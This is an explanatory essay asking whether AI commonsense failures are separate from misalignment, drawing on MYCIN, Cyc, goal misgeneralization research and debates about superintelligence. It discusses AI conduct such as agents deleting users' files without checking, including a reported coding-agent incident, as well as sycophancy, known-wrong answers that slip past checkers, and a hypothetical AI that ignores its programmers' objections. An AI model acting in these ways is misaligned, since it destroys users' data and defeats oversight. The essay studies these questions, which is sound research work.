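# Are failures of everyday physical and social common sense an independent source of AI harm?

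## What common sense is and what it would mean for its failures to be independent

Common sense is the everyday knowledge and judgement that nearly every adult has without special training, such as knowing that a dropped glass breaks or that it is inconsiderate to vacuum near a sleeping guest. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to give machines something like it since the 1950s. An AI system that lacks common sense, or fails to use it, can do harm. That harm may be an independent problem that better knowledge and judgement would fix, or it may be a form of misalignment, which means roughly that the system pursues something its makers or users did not want.

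An invented household case shows why the two are hard to separate. A robot is told to clear the table, which holds dinner plates, empty takeaway cartons, some flyers and its owner's passport. The robot washes the plates and puts everything else in the bin, which is put out for collection that night.

One possible explanation for this is ignorance, meaning that nothing in the robot's software connects the passport with the weeks of trouble that follow from losing it. Another is indifference. Perhaps the robot can explain what a passport is for, but its training rewarded empty tables and gave the passport no weight. Or the instruction may be at fault, because the owner said "clear" and meant "tidy". The robot's arm would make the same movements in every case, but the remedies differ. An ignorant robot needs the missing knowledge, an indifferent one needs a different training objective, and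 a careless owner needs to choose words better.

Blaming the instruction is less convincing than it looks, because people leave the normal case unsaid and mention only the exception. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, illustrated this convention in *Common Sense Reasoning*, part of a 1984 lecture. If a customer orders a bird cage, the builder leaves off the top, and the customer refuses to pay because the bird might fly away, a judge will side with the customer. If the builder puts a top on and the customer objects that the bird is a penguin, the judge will side with the builder. By that convention, the owner had no duty to mention the passport. The instruction is to blame only if its ordinary meaning included throwing the passport away ("throw out everything on that table"), and even then most adults would hold up the passport and ask.

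### Physical and social common sense

Physical common sense is everyday knowledge of how objects, bodies and spaces behave, which adults use without special training. Social common sense is everyday knowledge of what people want, mean, feel and take for granted. This division is common. *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (Gunning, 2018), written for the American defence research agency DARPA, divides the unstated background knowledge of daily life into intuitive physics, intuitive psychology and the common facts an average adult knows.

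*Cosmos-Reason1* (2025), a paper on AI models for robots and other physical machines, divides physical common sense into space, time and fundamental physics, with 16 finer categories. One of them is object permanence, the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight, which infants learn within months of birth by watching. People don't need school physics for any of this. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, another part of the 1984 lecture, McCarthy gives the example of a glass of water that he might knock off the podium. Everyone in the room knows, without solving the equations of fluid flow, that the glass will break and that the water will not splash ten feet.

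His social example is a patient who will not take a foul-tasting medicine unless convinced it is needed. Social common sense also includes manners. *ChatGPT is a Knowledgeable but Inexperienced Solver* (2023) gives the example of saying "thank you" with a request. The passport example requires a little physical common sense, to know that what goes out with the rubbish does not come back, and a little social common sense, to know that the owner wants the passport kept although nobody has said so.

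Brachman and Levesque (2021), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, define common sense as the ability to use ordinary experience effectively to achieve ordinary practical goals. They criticize AI research for having concentrated on collecting facts, when a person who says "use a little common sense" is asking for the right fact at the right moment. They suggest that people use common sense mostly when something unusual interrupts a routine. Finding a passport among the takeaway cartons is one such interruption.

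A question that spread on social media in February 2026 illustrates the gap: if the car wash is 50 metres away, should I walk or drive? Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Says Walk* that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. In a follow-up evaluation, only five of 53 models answered correctly every time. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reproduces two replies that recommend walking. One describes driving so short a distance as inefficient, and the other allows for driving only if the user has trouble walking. It is hard to believe that these systems lacked the information that a car wash washes cars. They based their answers on the short distance and did not take into account that the user needed to bring the car.

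If the robot can explain what a passport is for and still throws one away, it may be indifferent, or it may have failed to recall what it knows. Failing to recall knowledge is a failure of ability, so a correct explanation doesn't settle whether the robot lacked concern or ability.

### What counts as a commonsense failure

A commonsense failure is a harmful act or output that an ordinary adult with the same information would have seen to be wrong. The definition is meant to apply whatever the cause, whether ignorance or indifference. It excludes several things that are often confused with commonsense failures.

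A failure of perception is different from a failure of common sense. If the passport lay under a napkin and the robot's camera showed only the napkin, an adult looking at the same picture would have thrown the passport out too. The words "with the same information" exclude such cases, but imperfectly, because an adult might have lifted the napkin, and knowing when to look again is itself part of common sense.

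A robot that etches a marble table by wiping it with vinegar lacks specialist knowledge rather than common sense, since plenty of sensible adults would do the same. The two are hard to tell apart, even for researchers who set out to do so. For *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, Do, Li and colleagues (2024) asked trained annotators to sort the questions in two well-known tests of machine common sense. By their estimate, about 27 percent of the items in one test and 56 percent in the other required knowledge of the kind people look up or learn at school (one item asks whether electrons are smaller than mesons). The best signs that knowledge was common sense were that people could get it from their own experience and that it rested only on shared belief.

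In a software fault, the robot's decision may be correct but carried out wrongly. For example, the program identifies the passport and sends the command to put it on the shelf, but a bug supplies the coordinates of the bin. An ordinary slip involves no missing knowledge and no broken part, as when people who know exactly what they are doing sometimes keep the envelope and throw away the letter. A robot that puts the passport on the shelf in nineteen trials and in the bin on the twentieth has made something like a slip, but anyone who saw only the twentieth trial would mistake it for a lack of knowledge.

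The definition relies on an "ordinary adult", but adults disagree more than that phrase suggests. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) used ratings by 2,046 people of 4,407 short statements, many of them supposedly obvious. Each person said whether they agreed and whether they thought most others would. Nearly half of those who saw "Eighty percent of success is showing up" disagreed with it. People agreed much more often about plain, literal statements than about figures of speech, so they would probably agree on literal advice such as "do not throw away a passport". The standard is probably firm for broken glass and for people standing in front of cars, but it depends much more on which adult one asks when it comes to tact, humour and custom.

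### Why common sense was hard for machines

McCarthy set the problem in 1958 with *Programs with Common Sense*, which proposed an "advice taker", a program that people would improve by telling it things in a formal language instead of rewriting its code. By his definition, a program had common sense if it could work out for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it already knew and what people told it.

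The field first built programs with expert knowledge. MYCIN, a 1970s program, advised doctors on bacterial infections and did as well as specialists in tests. McCarthy's 1984 lecture *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* describes what happens when a user tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines. MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of the disease long before then. The program's rules covered bacteria, symptoms and antibiotics, but not death, doctors or hospitals.

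Supplying the missing knowledge proved very hard, partly because there is so much of it. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project began in 1984 with a ten-year plan to enter everyday knowledge by hand. By 2012 its public version held 239,000 concepts and about two million facts, according to Davis and Marcus's (2015) survey of the field, *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, but most of the facts only sorted things into categories. Davis and Marcus think the deeper problem is the long tail, the countless facts that are each rarely needed. For example, a robot waiter should not pour wine into a glass with a dead cockroach in it. Hardly any text mentions this, and the robot will hardly ever need to know it, but there are so many facts of this sort that one of them may matter at any time. It was also unclear how general to make each rule. A pin stuck into a carrot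 leaves a hole, but nobody had worked out whether that rule should extend to a spade in soil or a pin in water.

People also rarely write such things down. Lenat remarked that stating a commonsense fact to someone would probably confuse or insult them. This measurably affects systems that learn from human writing. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched the captions of about two billion images and estimated that only 0.1 percent used words such as "left of" or "under" to express a spatial relation, while the word "black" alone appeared in 3.2 percent. In the models they studied, more data and larger size did not make up for the omission, but asking caption writers for the unspoken details helped.

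Common sense also includes judging what is relevant, which adults do all day without being able to say how. Researchers who tried to describe actions in logic ran into what they called the frame problem. A program that moves a cup needs some way to conclude that the walls stay the same colour, without listing everything else that moving it leaves unchanged. Philosophers took this as a case of a wider puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes as how anyone decides on the basis of what is relevant without first going through everything that is not.

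Language models learn to produce text from enormous amounts of text, and they absorb much of what Cyc's staff typed in by hand. Missing facts therefore explain less about failures of common sense than they used to. Picking out the relevant facts is still a problem, as the car wash question shows.

### Three senses of "independent"

A system has a capability gap when it lacks an ability or knowledge that its task requires. It has an alignment gap when it is disposed to do something other than what its developers or users intend. The ignorant robot has a capability gap, the indifferent robot has an alignment gap, and a single robot can have both. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands on a computer or moving a robot's arm. An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did.

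The claim that commonsense failures are an independent source of harm could then mean any of three things, and an argument for one may not support the others.

Causal independence means that the harm can occur with no alignment gap at all. A single clear case would prove this possible, though not show how often it happens, and MYCIN is nearly such a case. Its rules served no competing purpose, and the doctors whose knowledge went into them presumably wanted patients to live. MYCIN never went into routine use, but if a hospital had followed its cholera advice, the patient would have died because of something missing from the program. Independence is harder to show for a system that has learned from much of the world's writing, because the system probably contains the relevant fact. One has to show that the system failed to use the fact, and not that something its training had favoured outweighed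 it.

Diagnostic independence means that an investigator can tell which gap caused a failure. Even when a model answers correctly, the reason can be hard to identify. Li and colleagues point out that a model may say "drive" to the car wash because the car has to be there, or because it favours driving whatever the errand. They therefore ask again with the errand changed to buying a gift card, so that walking becomes sensible and only a model that favours driving regardless would still say "drive". All ten models they tested on such pairs did better on the original questions alone than on the pairs. After an accident, an investigator usually has only one run to examine and no altered version to compare it with.

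Practical independence means that the harm would remain even if alignment were solved, and would need other remedies. A robot wholly devoted to its owner's wishes could still throw away the owner's passport if it didn't know what a passport was. Its devotion might prevent this if it could also tell when it lacked the knowledge to act, because it would then stop and ask. McCarthy complained that expert systems usually could not recognize their own limits. With MYCIN, the remedy was outside the program, because the physician was supposed to supply the common sense. A member of McCarthy's audience thought this was not enough, and argued that a patient is safe only if at least two of the three parties (program, physician and patient) have common sense.

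Independence can hold in one of these senses and fail in another. If ignorance causes a good share of accidents but nobody can tell which ones, causal independence holds and diagnostic independence fails. If well-aligned systems reliably asked before doing anything they could not undo, much of the harm that ignorance causes would go away even though the systems were still ignorant. That would weaken the practical claim but not the causal one. Some remedies also work without a diagnosis. If the household keeps its rubbish for a week before putting it out, the owner has time to find the passport, whether the robot was ignorant or indifferent.

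## How definitions separate a mistake from misalignment

Researchers disagree about how to recognize misalignment. Some look at what the system knew, some at what it was trying to do, and some at the goal it picked up in training. The same lapse of common sense can be a mistake by one standard and misalignment by another.

Two invented cases show where the definitions disagree. In the first, a bank uses a program to assess loan applications. The program has learned from past decisions to mark down applicants from a minority group, although nobody asked it to and it cannot report that it does so. In the second, a user asks a software agent to free some disk space, and the agent deletes a large folder without looking inside. The folder held the only copy of the user's photographs. The agent has never checked what it was about to delete.

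Some authors use "misalignment" so broadly that both cases are easy to classify. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), for example, applies the word to any visible breakdown that a programmer has to correct. The cases are harder to classify under narrower definitions.

### What the system knew

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind sorts the risks of very capable AI. It defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. A mistake is harm that follows directly from a short series of outputs when the system did not know they would have harmful consequences the developer did not intend. In the paper's example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line and burns it out, without knowing that the line needs maintenance. Its example of misalignment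 is a system that confidently gives answers it knows are wrong, and whose errors human checkers do not catch.

They separated mistakes from misalignment this way because the remedies differ. A developer has to guard against a misaligned system as it would against an adversary, whereas greater capability and ordinary safety engineering reduce mistakes. They also think mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm.

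If "knowingly" has its everyday meaning, both invented cases are mistakes, because the loan program cannot report its bias and the agent did not know what was in the folder. But Shah and colleagues, in a footnote, describe their notion of knowledge as very expansive. It covers cases where a model has learned an "instinctive" bias, and even cases where training has led a model to "honestly believe" that a harmful action is good.

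The fuller definition replaces knowledge with "intrinsic reasons". A system's behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for intrinsic reasons that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present somewhere in the system or its training. The system need not be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to detect it. Extrinsic reasons lie in the outside world. For example, a chatbot makes a mistake if it tells a normally funny joke about death to a user who is at a funeral but has not mentioned it.

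The paper gives biased loan decisions as an example of misalignment, because some part of the model changes its assessment according to the applicant's group. It compares such factors to a person's unconscious biases. The invented loan program therefore changes from a case of mistake to a case of misalignment, even though it would seem innocent if questioned.

The deleting agent is harder to classify because the examples use "reason" in two ways. In the loan example, the reason is whatever drives the output. In the funeral example, it is the fact that makes the output harmful. The first sense suggests misalignment, because the deletion was driven by the agent's own habit of not looking, perhaps formed because its training rewarded finished tasks and never penalized a skipped check. The second suggests a mistake, because the deletion was harmful only in that the photographs existed nowhere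 else, a fact the agent had never seen. This mistake is less excusable than the chatbot's, since the agent could have listed the folder's contents with one command, while nobody expects a chatbot to ask about funerals before every joke.

Both readings have problems. If the label depends on what caused the output, hardly any mistakes are left, because every output has some cause inside the system. If it depends on whether the system contains the fact that makes the output harmful, then it depends on how much the system has learned. MYCIN's cholera advice would be a mistake, because the program contained nothing about death for a probe to find. A language model that gave the same advice would almost certainly contain the information that cholera can kill within days, so its advice would count as misaligned. As a system learned more everyday facts, its remaining commonsense failures would change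 from mistakes to misalignment, even if its behavior stayed the same. One of the paper's examples of a mistake is an AI system that failed to recognize sarcasm and passed on the suggestion to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza. A probe of any large language model would probably find the information that glue is not food, so this failure would count as misalignment too.

Shah and colleagues say that their areas of risk can overlap and do not cover every risk. They expect many real cases to be mixtures that need remedies from more than one area. The case of the deleting agent may well combine a bad habit from training with a missing fact about the folder.

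*AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for harmful behaviour by agents, applies a simpler version of the knowledge criterion to the reasoning that an agent writes down before it acts. Reasoning that shows full understanding of the situation suggests a failure of values, while partial understanding suggests a possible capability gap or written reasoning that does not reflect what led to the action. The deleting agent would not mention photographs in its reasoning, so this approach would favour a capability gap. The loan program's reasoning would also leave out the applicant's group, but in that case the innocent explanation would be wrong.

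### What the system was trying to do

In 2018, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, proposed a different definition, under which an AI system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He has since called this intent alignment. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he described a system as misaligned if it is not trying to do what people want.

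This definition covers motives but not knowledge or ability. An aligned assistant can misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect or be wrong about its operator's tastes. In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned because it is trying to get what the operator wants. Learning about the oranges would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. The ignorant robot that threw away the passport would be aligned for the same reason.

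Companies do not always divide things like this. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) listed "misaligned goals" as a broad category of risk. One of its examples is an assistant that misunderstands a request to clean up a desktop and deletes all the files. Christiano would call that assistant aligned but incompetent, provided it meant well. OpenAI has a separate category, execution errors, for mistakes on tasks that the assistant did understand. Readers were also confused about what belonged under "misaligned goals." According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, a copyediting mistake had left the word "misalignment" out of the category, and people had already offered explanations of why it did not belong there.

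A similar split appeared in July 2026, after OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted some users' files. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote that this most often happened when the model tried to set up a temporary directory and made "an honest mistake", deleting the user's home directory instead (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI's safety documentation for the same model lists destructive actions among the tests for "agentic misalignment". Both descriptions can be right, because Sottiaux was describing what the model was trying to do, while the documentation classifies a type of behaviour.

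Christiano concedes that his definition is imprecise, because it is unclear how words like "motive" apply to an AI system. Inferring the motive from the training objective does not work. Evolution, for example, selected humans for reproduction, but most people are not trying to have as many children as possible.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a more exact test. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. Suppose the deleting agent values freed disk space at 10 points and everything else at zero. Deleting the folder is then worth 10, and leaving it alone is worth zero. If leaving it alone were guaranteed to free the same space, it would also be worth 10, so the agent intended to free the space. If leaving it alone were guaranteed to destroy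 the photographs, it would still be worth zero, so the agent did not intend to destroy them.

The test also shows that an agent can knowingly cause harm without intending it. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. But he does harm Alice knowingly, in the everyday sense of the word. A lack of harmful intent is therefore not enough for alignment in Christiano's sense, which also requires that the agent be trying to do what its user wants. An agent that deletes a folder of photographs because it cares only about disk space is misaligned, even though it has no aim of destroying photographs, while an agent that cares about its user's wishes and types the same command because it mistakes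 the folder for junk is aligned.

*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) draws this distinction for an agent that has permission to fix a storage overflow and deletes a production database. If the agent is still trying to free space, the fault is a single action that goes far beyond its task. If it now aims to destroy data, the fault is a changed objective. The framework treats both as violations of alignment, whereas under Christiano's definition an agent could make an honest mistake and still be aligned.

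A habit of never checking is some evidence that an agent is misaligned. On Christiano's account, an aligned system also tries to find out what its operator wants, and decides whether to ask by weighing the stakes, its own confidence and how annoying the question would be. It can misjudge these, so one unchecked deletion is compatible with good intentions. Good intentions are harder to believe in when an agent has never looked inside a folder, even though looking takes almost no effort. But the agent may simply not understand that folders can hold things nobody mentioned. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of reports of AI systems covertly pursuing their own goals, calls the boundary between following instructions badly and pursuing different goals "inherently blurred". It classifies unclear cases as ordinary error by default.

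The loan program looks better aligned by this criterion than by intrinsic reasons. If it is trying to pick the applicants who will repay, as the bank wants, its bias is an error of judgement, like that of a loan officer who means to be fair. Other learned biases may affect the aim itself. For example, a chatbot that praises whatever argument its user likes may be trying to win approval when the user wanted an honest opinion.

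One weakness of the intention criterion is that it sets no limit on how wrong a well-meaning system can be. A system might infer its user's wishes from a badly mistaken theory of how people behave, then pursue those inferred wishes with great skill. It would still be trying to do what the user wants, but for the user it would differ little from a system with its own goal.

### Which goal training produced

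Researchers also classify failures by how a wrong goal gets into a system. The International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describes two ways this happens. In goal misspecification, the goal that a developer or user gives the system is an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In goal misgeneralization, the system draws the wrong general lesson from its training.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses three objectives to distinguish misspecification from misgeneralization: the one designers intend, the one they build into training, and the one that best describes how the system behaves. Misspecification is a gap between the first and second, and misgeneralization is a gap between the second and third. The training score helps tell them apart, because a system with a misspecified goal scores well while doing something unwanted, whereas a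 system with a misgeneralized goal scores badly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can occur together.

The standard example of misgeneralization comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points (10), so the reward was correct. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, beside a wall. When the researchers put coins in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), found that such an agent collected the coin in 59.1 percent of levels, against 55.5 percent for a baseline agent. The small advantage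 may have come only from being better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues call this a wrong goal, rather than a failure to understand coins, because the agent kept its skills and used them consistently for something else. To identify that goal, they made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent went straight through the wall all 114 times it got there, which suggests that it had learned to move right, not to look for the wall or the coin.

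They also define the distinction mathematically, by comparing two explanations of the path τ that a system takes. One explanation treats the system as an agent that pursues some reward R. The other treats it as a device d, a fixed rule for reacting to each situation. Each explanation averages over the possible rewards or rules, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) × prior(R)

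p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) × prior(d)

Goal misgeneralization occurs if the system earns little of the intended reward in the new setting and p_agent is on average larger than p_device. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's old location was more than 99.9 percent likely to have come from an agent. The probability was about 7 percent for a path on which the system got stuck after the researchers moved the starting point. The calculation quickly becomes unworkable in larger settings, so the argument for the coin game relies on observed behaviour.

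Shah and colleagues add the condition that the system must be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning roughly that a little retraining or a better prompt would get it there much faster than starting from scratch. Their example is an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed skilfully and kept collecting penalties, which shows that it had learned a wrong goal. The evidence that the coin agent meets the condition is indirect. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the results, but this shows what an agent can learn from better training and doesn't establish what the finished agent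 could already do.

Some evidence favours the objection. The presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the part of the coin agent that estimated future reward, and the researchers write that such an agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new place. What looks like a preference may also depend on what is easy to see. For *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), researchers rewarded a simulated mouse for reaching cheese that usually lay on a dish. They deliberately encoded the dish several times in the mouse's view because this made the mouse more likely to learn to follow the dish. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that an agent can miss its goal while acting sensibly on false beliefs, and that its behaviour alone will not reveal this.

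At least one similar system fails even when it perceives its target. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network that had always found cheese near the top right corner of a maze in training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network often went to the corner anyway, although parts of it were tracking the cheese's actual location.

The dispute over the coin agent is partly about words. Langosco and colleagues take capabilities to be roughly an understanding of how the environment works, and goals to be roughly an understanding of the reward. Under these definitions, an agent's failure to learn that coins bring the reward is itself a wrong goal. A lack of physical common sense is a capability gap, because it concerns how the environment works. A lack of social common sense largely concerns what people want, so by analogy with the coin agent it would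 be a wrong goal, but Christiano counts it as a lack of competence.

The label can also apply to behavior that is merely silly. Shah and colleagues showed a language model ten worked examples in which it had to ask for two unknown numbers before doing a sum. Given the sum 6 + 2, with nothing unknown, the model asked, "What's 6?" They describe this as the misgeneralized goal of asking at least one question before answering. Their definition does not require the model to want anything, so almost any consistent foolish habit in an otherwise competent system can count as a goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) likewise compares consistent errors to misalignment and erratic ones to industrial accidents.

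Each of the two invented cases could have come from a misspecified goal or a misgeneralized one. If the bank wanted to predict repayment but trained its program on the decisions of prejudiced loan officers, it misspecified the goal. If the records were sound but the program learned to use group membership as a shortcut that worked only in those records, the goal misgeneralized. For the deleting agent, misspecification would mean that its training counted the space freed and ignored the files lost. Its goal could instead have misgeneralized if every folder in training was disposable, so that deleting without looking was never penalized, just as running right was never penalized while the coin was always there. If a line in the prompt telling the agent to look first is enough to make it check, it had the capability all along and its goal misgeneralized. If it still cannot tell photographs from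 junk after that instruction, it has a capability gap.

The table gives the label for each case under each definition.

| Definition | Loan program with a learned bias | Agent that never checks before deleting |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, in the everyday sense | Mistake | Mistake |
| Intrinsic reasons | Misalignment | Misalignment if the reason is its habit of not looking; mistake if the reason is the photographs it never saw |
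| Intention | Mistake, if it is trying to judge applicants as the bank wants | Mistake if it is trying to serve the user; misalignment if it is only trying to free space |
| Goal misspecification | Misalignment, if prejudiced decisions served as the training target | Misalignment, if training rewarded freed space and ignored lost files |
| Goal misgeneralization | Misalignment, if group membership was a shortcut that worked only in training | Misalignment, if every training folder was disposable and the agent is able to check; otherwise a capability gap |

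## Whether understanding what people want leads an AI to do it

Some researchers think a truly intelligent machine could not do something monstrous to fulfil a request, because it would know that nobody wanted that. They would expect the deleting agent to look inside the folder if it could correctly say, before starting work, that users mind losing the only copy of their photographs. If they are right, a serious alignment gap is always a capability gap too. Other work suggests the reverse, that much of what people call alignment research is an attempt to teach machines common sense. If either argument succeeded, commonsense failures and misalignment would be the same problem.

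### Why a dangerous AI might have to know better

In 2012 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximize human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. In a similar story from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, a superintelligent machine sets out to make people happy and rewires their brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) argues that such stories are incoherent. He points out that most people would question the sanity of a person who proposed this, so it is odd to describe a machine that proposes the same thing as superintelligent.

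Set out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. A machine that can carry out such a plan against human resistance must be very intelligent.
2. A very intelligent machine has common sense.
3. Common sense includes knowing what people mean by a request.
4. A machine that knows what people mean by a request does what they mean.

Some people argue that a machine able to put humanity in jars would understand that people don't want this, and so wouldn't be inclined to do it. They often leave the step from understanding to doing unstated, and most of the dispute is about that step.

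Loosemore defends the claim that a superintelligence that understood what people want would do it, without assuming that the machine shares human values. He imagines the programmers telling the nanny AI that its reasoning can go wrong, and that a plan which conflicts with their intentions is a perfect example. The scenario works only if the nanny replies, "I don't care," which he thinks a superintelligence could not coherently say. It would know that its concepts are vague, that its knowledge may be out of date and that limited resources cut its calculations short. The "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" is his name for the assumption that it would still treat its conclusions as beyond question. He predicts that a machine built on that doctrine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

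Bill Hibbard raised a related objection in 2006 against Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI whose goal came from a neural network trained to recognize smiling faces, and which ended up filling the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard asked how a machine could be clever enough to control the galaxy yet too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. Yudkowsky answered that even a million training pictures might not teach the network to exclude tiny smileys if none of the pictures showed one. His machine has a crude part that defines the goal and a sophisticated part that pursues it. The sophisticated part could learn all about faces without that knowledge changing the goal.

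Loosemore thinks this is a weakness of one kind of design, in which goals are explicit statements and the rest of the program works to fulfil them. He contrasts it with a second kind, in which many small elements adjust to one another at once, as he believes they do in the brain. The same wide context would shape both the goals and the thinking of such a system. He counts the people then alive, about seven billion, as working examples of the second kind, and says no system of the first kind comes near human ability.

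The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a different reason to think that understanding what people want would lead an AI to do it. In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), she responds to an example from Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, in which a climate control system restores carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels by eliminating the human population. She replies that it will not be easy to insert an objective into a generally intelligent machine, whose objectives would develop along with the rest of its intelligence, through life in human society. Common sense, values and social judgment, which she thinks general intelligence requires, would temper how the machine pursued those objectives. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022), she wrote that nothing in current psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of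 an intelligence separate from goals and values.

Mitchell admits that she cannot prove this. Her evidence comes from human beings, in whom intelligence and values did develop together, but even a human can be intelligent without having good values. A good con artist, for example, understands what the victim wants and fears, and uses that understanding to rob them.

### Knowing without caring

Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument in a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He accepts that a superintelligence would understand its makers' wishes but denies that it would therefore act on them. The programmers have to write its goal at the start, when they do not fully understand human values themselves. By the time the machine understands those values, it is already pursuing the goal they wrote.

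Bensinger argues that programmers cannot simply tell a machine to adopt better values once it is clever enough to understand them. Somebody must turn that instruction into code too, because there is no "ghost in the machine" that already knows what the programmers mean by it. Matthew Barnett (2023) quotes this argument in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, along with an analogy from MIRI's 2017 research agenda. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not suddenly find contraception abhorrent, because understanding the process that made them does not make them feel a duty to serve it.

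Russell gives much the same reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had called it impossible for a program to be smart enough to subvert human society to achieve its assigned goals and yet not understand the problems it was causing people. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell agrees that the machine may be well aware of those problems, but says they are "none of its concern" if its objective leaves out what people stand to lose. He relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. For example, making a self-driving car a better driver does not lead it to refuse addresses divisible by 17.

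Bensinger and Russell can therefore accept that a very intelligent machine would know what people mean, but both deny that it would do what they mean. To reject Mitchell's version, they must deny something more, because she counts values as part of intelligence itself. Russell can grant the machine any amount of common sense if the term covers only everyday knowledge, but if it includes caring about people, he must deny that a very intelligent machine has it.

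A commenter in the discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* answers Loosemore's point about fallibility by distinguishing doubt about one's beliefs from doubt about one's goal. If the nanny's goal is to bring human brain chemistry as close as possible to a recorded sample, it can accept that its beliefs and its reasoning could be wrong. But the goal is not a belief about what the programmers wanted, so when they protest, the nanny learns only that they are unhappy, not that its goal is mistaken.

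This argument applies to a machine whose goal is kept separate from its knowledge, and Loosemore can reply that nobody has to build one. He proposes "checking code" that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called a check of this kind an extremely good idea, but he warned that a machine told to maximize the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore finds this absurd, since a machine that has to ask before acting would have to ask before rewiring anyone. He is right about a rule that requires permission first, but Yudkowsky's machine was following a different rule, to maximize satisfaction, and builders could implement the wrong one. Engineers would have to add the checking code, because intelligence alone would not supply it.

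The exchange is about machines that nobody can stop, but far less capable machines can cause ordinary accidents. MYCIN could not have resisted anyone, yet its cholera advice would have killed a patient. Skill at one task also doesn't guarantee common sense about another. Russell (2022) notes in *If We Succeed* that a chess program plans very well but cannot remember at all, and that abilities vary too much between tasks for a single scale of intelligence to apply. Even if Loosemore is right about superintelligence, a system with a few strong skills and permission to delete files can do harm through a lack of common sense.

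### How far alignment is the teaching of common sense

The opposite argument begins with the frame problem, the difficulty of telling a program what an action leaves unchanged. In the original version, described by McCarthy and Patrick Hayes in 1969, a program needed a separate statement for each fact that each action did not affect. A program with n actions and m facts might need n × m of these statements, so a household robot with 50 actions and 1,000 facts could need 50,000.

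A related problem is that actions have indirect consequences. Moving a table, for example, also moves the vase on it. Another is that an action has more preconditions than anyone can list. McCarthy's example was crossing a river in a rowboat, which requires unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other, and people can always think of another requirement. He later developed circumscription, a form of logic that lets a program assume things are as expected unless it has information to the contrary.

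In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. The robot's objective covers only the cleaning, so it gives no weight to anything else in the room. The paper calls such damage a negative side effect. A penalty for broken vases would protect only vases, and *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that in a complex environment, too many kinds of things can be damaged for designers to penalize every kind of damage. To avoid side effects, an agent has to understand the value of everything around it compared with the importance of its task.

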